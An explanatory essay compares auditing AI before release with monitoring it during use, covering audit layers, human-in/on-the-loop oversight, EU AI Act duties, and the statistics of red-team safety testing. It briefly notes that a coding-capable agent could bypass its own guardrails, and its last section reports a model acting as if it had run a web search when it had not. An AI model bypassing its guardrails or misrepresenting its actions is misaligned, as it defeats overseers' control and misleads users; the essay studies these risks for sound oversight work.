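# Governing AI by observing it in operation or by auditing it before release

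## What can be overseen, when, and by whom

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a medical test or a job interview. They have also begun to use AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with other software, often without a person approving each step. Overseeing AI means checking that such systems do what their makers and users claim, and correcting them when they do not. One approach is to examine the model, the data behind it and the maker's procedures. Another is to watch the system in use and check whether the people around it have a real part in its decisions. Several writers argued in 2026 that audits, the main tool of the first approach, examine AI only before it acts or after it has done damage.

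For example, an employer buys a tool that scores each job application and proposes a shortlist. Before the purchase, testers tried it on old applications. Once a year, an auditor reviews the past year's decisions and compares, for instance, the shares of male and female applicants who were shortlisted. A recruiter approves every shortlist before invitations go out. The company that developed the tool is its *provider*, and the employer, which uses it under its own authority, is the *deployer*.

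Much of the quarrel over audits comes from treating different checks, made at different times, as one. With a hiring tool, for example, an opponent of audits can say that the testers never saw this year's applicants and that the auditor arrives months after the rejected ones have gone elsewhere. A defender can answer that the recruiter sees one shortlist at a time, cannot tell from it how the tool treats women in general, and knows nothing about the data that shaped the scores.

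### What an audit examines

An audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system or its maker against stated claims or standards at a given time. The choice of standard can determine the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool produced false alarms more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that it was fair by another measure, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in every group, and both sides could cite the same data. An auditor of a tool that shortlists job applicants faces a similar choice. The standard could be equal shares of men and women on the shortlist, or equal accuracy for both in identifying people who would do the job well, and the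 tool may meet one and fail the other.

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) sorts audits into three layers by what they examine. The layers are designed for generative AI, where one company trains a general model and many others build products on it.

| Layer | Object | What the auditor asks | Access the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance audit | The organisation that develops the model | Are its procedures and quality management adequate? Did it document how it built the model? Who answers for failures? | Highest: documents, staff, facilities, sometimes training data |
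| Model audit | The model, after training and before anyone adapts it | How well does it perform? How does it cope with unexpected inputs? Can an attacker extract its training data? | Medium: the model's parameters and training data, but not the company's internal processes |
| Application audit | A product that uses the model | Is its purpose lawful, and within the model's intended uses? What does it do to the people it affects? | Lowest: the ability to query the product, sometimes its input data |

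If the screening tool runs on another company's language model, that company is the one subject to governance and model audits. The test before purchase and the yearly audit are both application audits. Mökander and colleagues leave discrimination mostly to application audits. A model audit can trace a bias back to the training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction, so nobody can settle it for a model with many possible uses.

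The layers also depend on each other. An auditor can check that a hiring tool stays within the underlying model's intended uses only if the model's developer has written those uses down, which a governance audit requires. Records of what the tool did should also reach the developer and inform the next version. If the developer has stated no limits for the model, an employer's audit of the tool alone will be incomplete.

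### Who audits, and with what access

An organisation's own staff carry out an *internal* audit, and independent outsiders carry out an *external* one. Internal audit in the established business sense is more than a company testing its own product. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information. Despite its name, a company may outsource this function. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling it "evaluation" or "assurance" when a product team checks its own work.

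Internal auditors have more access than external auditors but less independence. They can see nearly everything, but outsiders have reason to doubt their reports, and managers can ignore recommendations that threaten the business. Mökander and colleagues therefore want external auditors to do any audit the law requires. They add that private auditors picked and paid by the company they audit depend on its goodwill, which raises the risk of collusion.

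External auditors differ in what they can see. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, trusted third parties get partial access, regulators get partial or full access, and outside researchers and ordinary users can only submit inputs and look at outputs. A researcher could still learn something about the screening tool by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. But only an auditor with the provider's permission or legal authority to inspect the tool could find out whether the provider trained it on the employer's past hires.

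### Before release, and after the decision

The terms "pre-deployment" and "post-hoc" cause confusion because they refer to different events. A pre-deployment audit happens before a *system* goes into use, while a post-hoc review happens after a *decision*. The yearly audit of the screening tool is post-hoc because it examines choices already made, and it is not pre-deployment because the tool has been running for a year. It draws on what the tool did with real applicants, which no test before the purchase could show. Diakopoulos notes that audits after deployment may follow an event, recur at intervals or run continuously.

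Critics often treat inventories of AI systems and audits of their decisions as the same kind of oversight. In the opinion piece *Governing AI that actually listens*, Mavračić, the founding director of a firm called Symbiotic Dynamics, groups inventories with risk registers, checklists and post-hoc reviews, and objects that they all oversee the organisation and never the AI itself. The objection is fair for an inventory, but not for an audit that examines a year of a tool's own decisions.

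Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, distinguishes governance before an agent acts from governance afterwards, faults both, and wants governance to move "from before and after to during". The two have different problems. Someone writing a rule in 2024 cannot foresee what an agent will decide in 2026. An investigation that ends in 2027 cannot undo what happened in 2025, but that is a problem only to the extent that the harm cannot be repaired. Mavračić's example is a device that decides at two in the morning whether to give a patient insulin, where a later review cannot help the patient. A rejected job applicant is in a better position because the employer can reopen the application, although somebody else may have the job by then.

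*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) offers criteria for deciding which rules a machine should enforce at the moment of action. A rule suits this kind of enforcement when the harm must be prevented, a machine can observe the relevant facts at that moment, the rule is clear-cut, applying it takes little social or ethical judgement, and mistakes are hard to undo. "Do not score applicants by date of birth" meets most of these criteria. "Do not disadvantage older applicants" fits them less well, because the disadvantage may show only across hundreds of decisions, and somebody has to judge whether the job itself explains it. By these criteria, the second rule should be checked by an audit after the decisions are made.

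Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or its users change. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about a company's governance slowest, though their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Such change is called *drift*, and it can start with people as well as software. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes how a tool approved as decision support can end up making the decision, because the people around it defer to its output and sign off as a formality. This could happen to the screening tool without any change to its code or approval papers.

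### Watching a system while it runs

Runtime observation means collecting and examining evidence of what a system does while it operates. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any kind of measurement once a system is at least partly in use. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts. Their six categories cover whether the system still functions as intended, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. Vadlamani and colleagues use the same categories as targets for audits, so continuous auditing differs little from monitoring. One remaining difference is that an audit ends with a judgment against a standard, while observation may only gather evidence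 for that judgment.

It helps to separate the forms of observation by what each can change:

- **Logging** keeps a record: each application, its score, the version of the tool, the recruiter's response. By itself it changes nothing, but an auditor has little to work with if it is missing.
- **Aggregate statistics** sum up many cases, such as the weekly share of women on shortlists. They can expose a pattern that no single case contains. They can also protect privacy, at the price of detail.
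- **Alerts** tell a person that a figure has crossed a threshold, for instance that the share of women has halved since last month. Somebody then has to respond.
- **Interception** checks an action before it takes effect. The employer's software might hold back a rejection message until it has confirmed that the tool read the whole application.

Only interception can stop a decision while it is being made. ISACA's *The AI Intervention Layer*, a blog post from a professional association for auditors and security staff, lists three outcomes for it: let the action proceed, let it proceed in a reduced form, or stop it and pass it to someone with more authority. According to the post, an arrangement that can observe but not intervene in this way does not count as operational governance. That seems too strong for hiring. Every shortlist might pass inspection even though hardly anyone over fifty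 reached one that year, and finding that pattern takes statistics.

An organisation can move from one form of oversight to the next. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes first recording an agent's actions without blocking any. The checking software then makes "shadow" decisions, which are not enforced, and reviewers examine where these differ from existing practice. After that, the software starts blocking a few well-understood kinds of action, and more kinds later. The paper also treats reviewers' time as part of the control system, because reviewers who receive too many harmless cases start to approve mechanically or bypass the check.

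Watching a system in operation does not require giving people a part in its decisions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) sets out a runtime layer for robots in which human approval is only one part, alongside automatic interruption when something looks abnormal, recovery and logging.

### Gates and switches

People often describe a human overseer as "in" or "on" the loop, but they use these phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace this spatial picture with a causal test by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

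A person is a **human in the loop** in a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is a **human on the loop** if the process produces its decision by default, but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override the decision, or to change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. At the fifth level of a well-known scale of automation from 2000, the computer acts if the human approves; at the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. This is only one more step towards automation on the scale, but it is a causal change of kind, because if the human does not respond, the process stops at level five but continues at level six.

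People on the loop can intervene in three modes. In the *synchronous* mode, they can act before an individual decision takes effect, however long the review takes. For example, if the employer holds back a week's decisions until someone has reviewed them on Friday, the review is still synchronous. In the *asynchronous* mode, they review at intervals and correct the system's later behaviour. In the *anticipatory* mode, they set limits on a live process in advance and revise them based on how it behaves.

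The recruiter is in the loop for invitations, because none goes out without the recruiter's approval, however routine the click becomes. Rejections are different if the tool sends them to everyone below a cut-off without waiting for the recruiter. For those applicants, who may be most of them, the recruiter can at best step in to stop the tool, and cannot do even that if the rejected names never appear on the screen.

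Baum and Laux exclude pure post-hoc auditing from their main subject, but they class periodic review as asynchronous involvement if it can correct the running system. The yearly auditor is therefore on the loop if the findings can lead to new settings or retraining. As Diakopoulos stresses, an audit only produces information. Others have to act on it, so an auditor whose report nobody is bound to read cannot correct the system. The personnel manager who sets the cut-off, forbids the use of postcodes and revisits both after each audit is on the loop in the anticipatory mode. The people who tested the system before its purchase are outside the scheme, because there was no live process yet for them to correct.

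A second dimension is how people reach their judgement. In a *complementary* arrangement, the recruiter could have formed the same view without the tool, say by reading the applications and then weighing the score beside them. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the recruiter could not have formed the same view without it. For example, a recruiter who has looked at scores for years may have learned from them what a good applicant looks like. The recruiter's approval is still required, but it is a weaker independent check.

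Neither position amounts to *human oversight* in the full sense. Baum and Laux reserve that term for a person on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. One person may hold both roles, and employers will be tempted to make the recruiter the tool's overseer as well. The recruiter would then be monitoring a process they take part in, and would also be at risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Where this is unavoidable, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at another level, who looks at aggregate patterns or at compliance. The yearly auditor could fill that role. The causal test does not establish whether the recruiter's own part in the decision is legitimate.

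### Where the parties put the weight

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for auditing both AI systems and the companies that develop them. They want outside experts with deep access to confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the developers of the most capable models, and to judge those developers' practices against relevant standards. They argue that risk comes from software, hardware and company decisions together, so a rigorous test of one model can still give a false picture of the overall risk. A model can also do harm through theft or internal use before its public release, and watching the public product would not reveal that harm. A developer under pressure to release also has a conflict of interest in judging its own precautions. The two highest of the proposal's four levels of assurance, which rely least on the company's word, are not yet feasible.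 The proposal also covers developers but not firms that only deploy models, so it would apply to the company that developed the screening tool's language model but not to the employer.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue for governing agents as they act. An agent may take a different route each time it performs the same task, so a tester has no single behaviour to verify beforehand. The violations that matter also often lie in a sequence of actions. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing an outsider after reading confidential records may be a leak. Suppose the screening tool is an agent with access to the employer's personnel files. It may be allowed to read sick-leave records for one purpose and to rank internal candidates for another, but doing the second after the first is a breach. Ordinary access control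 cannot catch this, because it permits or forbids each kind of action regardless of what came before. A written instruction to the model only makes the breach less likely.

As a remedy, the paper proposes a policy function that takes four inputs (which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation) and returns the probability that the next step would break a rule. Software outside the agent evaluates this function before each step. The paper is a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. Its argument is much stronger for agents than for a tool that only scores applications, because such a tool has hardly any sequence of steps in which something could go wrong.

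Others agree that governance should focus on the runtime but propose different methods. *SARC* (2026) adds a way of referring doubtful actions to people that accounts for how long each action remains reversible. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes ignoring the agent's reasoning and requiring independent evidence that the preconditions for an action hold. For example, before rejecting a nurse for lack of a licence, the tool would need confirmation from the licensing body. Mavračić wants agents to have their rules built in, because central platforms cannot keep up with thousands of agents. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as self-regulation, since an agent that can write code could in principle use that ability to bypass its own guardrails.

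Kaptein and colleagues and Rohde also disagree about the role of people. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one step that a policy may call for, useful if the reviewer gets the right information and not too many requests. Rohde considers human influence the purpose of governance. Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", a separate layer that watches for drift and gives people a way to intervene, so that they can understand and redirect a system rather than be only formally present.

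A third group combines the methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Rao and colleagues also present monitoring as a complement to pre-release tests, which take place in controlled settings and cannot reproduce real use. Vadlamani and colleagues want audits to continue throughout a system's life. The groups also overlap. Brundage and colleagues ask for continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic audits and reviews after major changes, and Kaptein and colleagues would keep access control and the other existing safeguards as layers of defence.

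It is still disputed how far one kind of check can make up for the failure of another. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm. If it is not, developers need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended. The employer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The more reliably it can catch bad shortlists through the recruiter and the logs, the less it needs to know about how the tool arrived at its scores.

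## What current law requires before release and during use

The law partly determines how much an employer must find out about a hiring tool before using it, and how closely the employer must monitor it afterwards. Most current regimes require some of both. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the Act as amended in July 2026. The Act relies mainly on work that the provider does before release, and for most systems the provider assesses that work itself.

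The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people. A tool that scores job applicants profiles them, so it is high-risk.

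### The EU's timetable

Annex III systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
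| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The new dates apply to the sections containing the rules on risk management, human oversight and deployers. The articles on monitoring by providers and on incident reports are elsewhere in the Act and kept the general starting date of August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice announcing draft guidance on incident reports, also gave that date, though it predates the amendment. But both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed ones. The duties to monitor and report therefore probably do not apply until December 2027.

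The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly or it is meant for public authorities. The provider may keep selling new copies of the same model. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2028 that first went on sale in 2027, and neither the employer nor the provider would owe any of the duties described below. This exemption fits poorly with what is known about drift, because a tool's effects can change while its design stays the same.

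The Commission's guidance is still incomplete. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk came out at the same time as the final text of the Omnibus. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

### Before a system reaches the market

The provider starts with risk management (Article 9). It identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act gives no figure for these thresholds, so the provider of the hiring tool might decide beforehand how far error rates for men and women may differ. Article 9 also describes risk management as a process that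 runs for the system's whole life and uses data from monitoring.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which often requires sensitive data such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Omnibus widened a narrow permission to use such data for finding and correcting bias, and the permission now covers deployers as well as providers. An employer may therefore check its own shortlists by ethnic origin if no other data will do and strict safeguards are in place, but this provision does not require it to.

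The provider then writes technical documentation (Article 11), which must include a plan for monitoring the system after release. An assessor who reads the documentation before release can therefore see how the provider intends to monitor the system.

The last step is the conformity assessment (Article 43), in which the provider shows that the system meets the requirements. For every area in Annex III except biometrics, the provider does this by internal control, without a *notified body* (an officially designated outside assessor). The company that made the hiring tool therefore assesses it and signs the declaration. Mökander and colleagues wanted external auditors to do any legally required audit, and New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more Annex III systems, but must consider how well internal control has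 worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

After release, national market surveillance authorities may inspect the documentation and the training data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge conformity and other checks have not settled the matter. These powers go well beyond the access most external auditors get, but an authority has to decide to use them.

Deployers that are public bodies, private firms providing public services, or users of certain credit and insurance systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it (Article 27). Ordinary private employers have no such duty. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, how people will oversee the system and what happens if a risk materialises. The Commission has drafted a template for it and opened the draft to comment in *Commission seeks feedback on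 draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

### While the system is in use

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for as long as the system's purpose warrants, and for at least six months. If the employer deleted its logs after six months, its auditor would have only half the records needed for a yearly audit.

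Article 14 treats human oversight mainly as a matter of design. The provider must build the system, or specify measures for the deployer, so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and stop the system. Baum and Laux call this having somebody on the loop. Article 14 requires people in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts decisions made solely by machine.

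Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a recruiter who is not allowed to overrule the tool does not qualify. The employer must also monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must tell its workers before introducing the tool at the workplace, and tell applicants that the tool plays a part in decisions about them.

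Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its product across all its customers. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that the system still meets the requirements it met at release. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. Under the Omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, which gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their organisation but makes it harder to compare monitoring between providers.

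Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them (Article 73). The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. But the deadline runs only from when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so discrimination against women can go unreported if nobody computes their share of the shortlists.

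None of these articles requires a general check on each action before it takes effect. The duties that apply during use require records, capable overseers and prompt reaction, and intercepting actions is one of several ways to meet them. The duties before release constrain providers more, because a provider cannot lawfully sell the system without completing them.

### Does Article 14 require a check on every action?

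What an overseer should look at is fairly clear for a tool that scores applications, but unclear and disputed for an agent. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argued that an agent's deployer can satisfy Article 14 only by overseeing it action by action. Sirkkavaara used the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data to make the same point about sequences of actions as Kaptein and colleagues. On this view, a dashboard of monthly averages does not meet the requirement that oversight be effective during use.

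Sirkkavaara derives four properties that the oversight software needs:

- For every consequential action, it permits, refuses or refers the action to a person, and records the reason.
- Each risk score comes with a measure of uncertainty. A risk of 0.4 that could lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85 calls for more caution than one between 0.35 and 0.45.
- The log shows tampering. Each entry can carry a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain.
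- The software recalibrates its scores as outcomes come in, because tools and user behaviour change.

Article 14 can also be read as requiring only that the system as a whole be well designed. It covers how providers design and supply a system, and requires measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to override an output in any particular situation, which is a weaker requirement than having to decide on every output. On this reading, a provider could comply by limiting the agent's permissions, showing its activity to a trained person and supplying a reliable way to stop it.

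In a reply to the post, Remy Wehrung moved partway towards this second reading. Wehrung asked why anyone had given one agent all three permissions, and wanted deployers to justify every authority they delegate. Wehrung also warned that checking every step could become a regime of permanent prior authorisation, and noted that banks do not review each employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction in real time and send only a small fraction to people, and added that without a record of what the agent did, a deployer's justification rests only on its own word. Wehrung never claimed that design alone was enough, and the two eventually agreed that each layer depends on the other.

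The design reading is the stronger account of the legal minimum. Sirkkavaara concedes that the Act prescribes no technical architecture, and writes as if deployers had to defend their oversight before a notified body, though notified bodies take no part in assessing most Annex III systems. Still, the minimum rises with the agent's autonomy. Someone who learns of a data export only after it has happened cannot override it, so for an agent that can export data, a check before certain actions may be the only measure proportionate to the risk. Article 14 applies only to high-risk uses, which excludes many agents that write software or run errands.

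### Developers of the most capable models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates developers of very large models, regardless of how the models are used. As passed in 2025, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

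SB 53 also imposes duties that continue after release. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

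*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Verification still needs work, and the paper calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluations and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

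Singer and colleagues think California's experience can give evidence to federal policymakers, who face similar questions. They expect many governments to want assurance that developers have tested a model properly before release, or reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

### Approval that allows for change

In some sectors, regulators have tried to join the two stages more closely. In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve future changes together with the product. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes its intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, a maker of software that detects strokes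 might commit to retraining it on images from new scanners and to releasing the update only if it misses no more strokes than before on a fixed set of test cases.

The AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Both rules allow planned improvements without a new review each time, but neither covers changes that nobody foresaw.

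The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs an AI Live Testing scheme, which supports firms while they try out AI systems in real market conditions. The firm and the regulator can see how safeguards perform with actual customers, and the ordinary financial rules continue to apply. One reason such contact between firms and the regulator is useful, according to Nassr and Mueller (2026) in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, is that many in the sector find it hard to say how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, and others struggle to set thresholds for fairness.

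Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's tools and data access before deployment, test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards. They should also define in advance which steps, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. This is less demanding than requiring a recorded verdict on every consequential action.

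American bank regulators have taken the opposite approach to agents. Guidance called SR 11-7 had shaped how banks validate and monitor their models since 2011. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers models from development and testing through validation and monitoring. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, validation should generally come before first use, with exceptions for urgent business needs if the bank has other controls in place.

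However, the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are novel and changing fast. It therefore covers a statistical model that scores borrowers but not an agent that handles the loan application, even though the case for watching each step is stronger for the agent. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

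## What testing before release can and cannot establish

Suppose a hiring tool shows no failures in the tests that the EU's AI Act requires before sale. How much this proves depends on the number of tests and how closely they resembled the tool's later work.

### How many clean tests are enough

Say the tool sometimes misreads an application and rejects a qualified person, with the same unknown probability p each time. The chance that it handles one application correctly is 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the chance that it handles n of them correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean results want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

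(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If n independent tests show no failure, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

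After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models at the scale of real use by multiplying each model's failure rate by the number of uses, which gives the expected number of failures. At 3 failures in 10,000 uses, a system used a million times a day would be expected to fail 300 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the provider would need about three million clean tests. A computer can easily run a scoring tool that many times, but it is hard to find three million realistic applications and judge whether the tool got each one right.

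The tests cannot rule out as many as 300 mistakes, but the true number may be far lower. The importance of this bound also depends on who is relying on the result. For an employer with 5,000 applicants a year, the same bound comes to one or two mistakes a year.

Kaur disagrees with critics who treat safety tests as nearly worthless. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that complied with 1 in 100 such requests would have only a 0.5% chance of complying with none of the 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model that complied with 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a clean result, and one that complied with 1 in 10,000 would have a 95% chance, so the test provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

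The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but real test sets often consist of a few templates with many variants. A model that handles one variant tends to handle the others. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 tests provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The figure of 300 failures a day then rises to roughly 1,000.

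Testers can sometimes forecast rare failures from a small set of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer as a pass or a fail. Some requests that a model nearly always refuses still occasionally produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows, so the researchers could use 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin for a release decision, but the forecasts are much more informative than 900 refusals alone. They also depend on the requests in use coming from the same distribution as those in the test.

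Skilled attackers can also replace many routine tests, provided their methods succeed more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Matching that with a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers, if dangerous models fail once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000. If the attack instead worked on 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds only by a factor of 1.5. To learn these rates, testers have to try the attack on a model they know is dangerous. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

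Finding a failure is much more conclusive than finding none. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon and the testers can reproduce the answer, they have proved that the model has the capability. But tests of behaviour cannot prove that a capability is absent, as Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues point out in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper from the London organisation Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They think it is even harder to establish what a system *tends* to do, because that takes a representative sample of all the settings in which people might use it.

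### When tests stop resembling use

If the tests differ from real use, even three million clean results don't guarantee that a system will work after release. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which the system fails only on a kind of input that is rare in the tests but makes up most of real use. For example, a hiring tool might have a perfect record on graduates' applications in testing and then be used on applications from warehouse staff.

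Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This gap is weak evidence against the test prompts, because attacks should look different from ordinary use. No large public collection of real attacks exists, so we don't know whether the test prompts resemble them.

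Even tests that match real use at release may not match it for long. Applicants may start writing their letters with chatbots, so that a hiring tool scores a style that was rare in testing. A hospital may buy a tool that its provider tested on applicants for office jobs. The provider may also replace the underlying language model with a newer one, leaving test results for a version that is no longer in use.

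New tools and data can have the same effect without any change to the model. Sharkey and colleagues use the word *affordances* for what a system's surroundings allow it to do, such as browsing the internet or running code. A model that cannot add six-digit numbers may manage it once it can use an online calculator. A model with no skill in cyberattacks may acquire some if its operator adds an attack program's manual to its instructions.

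Drift is therefore a good reason not to treat a test result as permanent, but it is a weaker objection to testing itself, because a provider can test again. Sharkey and colleagues want a renewed audit whenever a developer changes a system's tools, its standing instructions or the database it draws on. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. That requires good records, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for reports that name the system version, the test environment and the assumptions linking test behaviour to risk. These measures work for deliberate changes, but not for changes such as a shift in how applicants write, which nobody reports to the auditor.

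OpenAI has tried to make pre-release tests resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a given user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations and compared the two counts. They studied several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

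Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replays got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional test built from difficult prompts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which they consider fixable. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. It was better mainly when rates changed, which is when a forecast is most useful.

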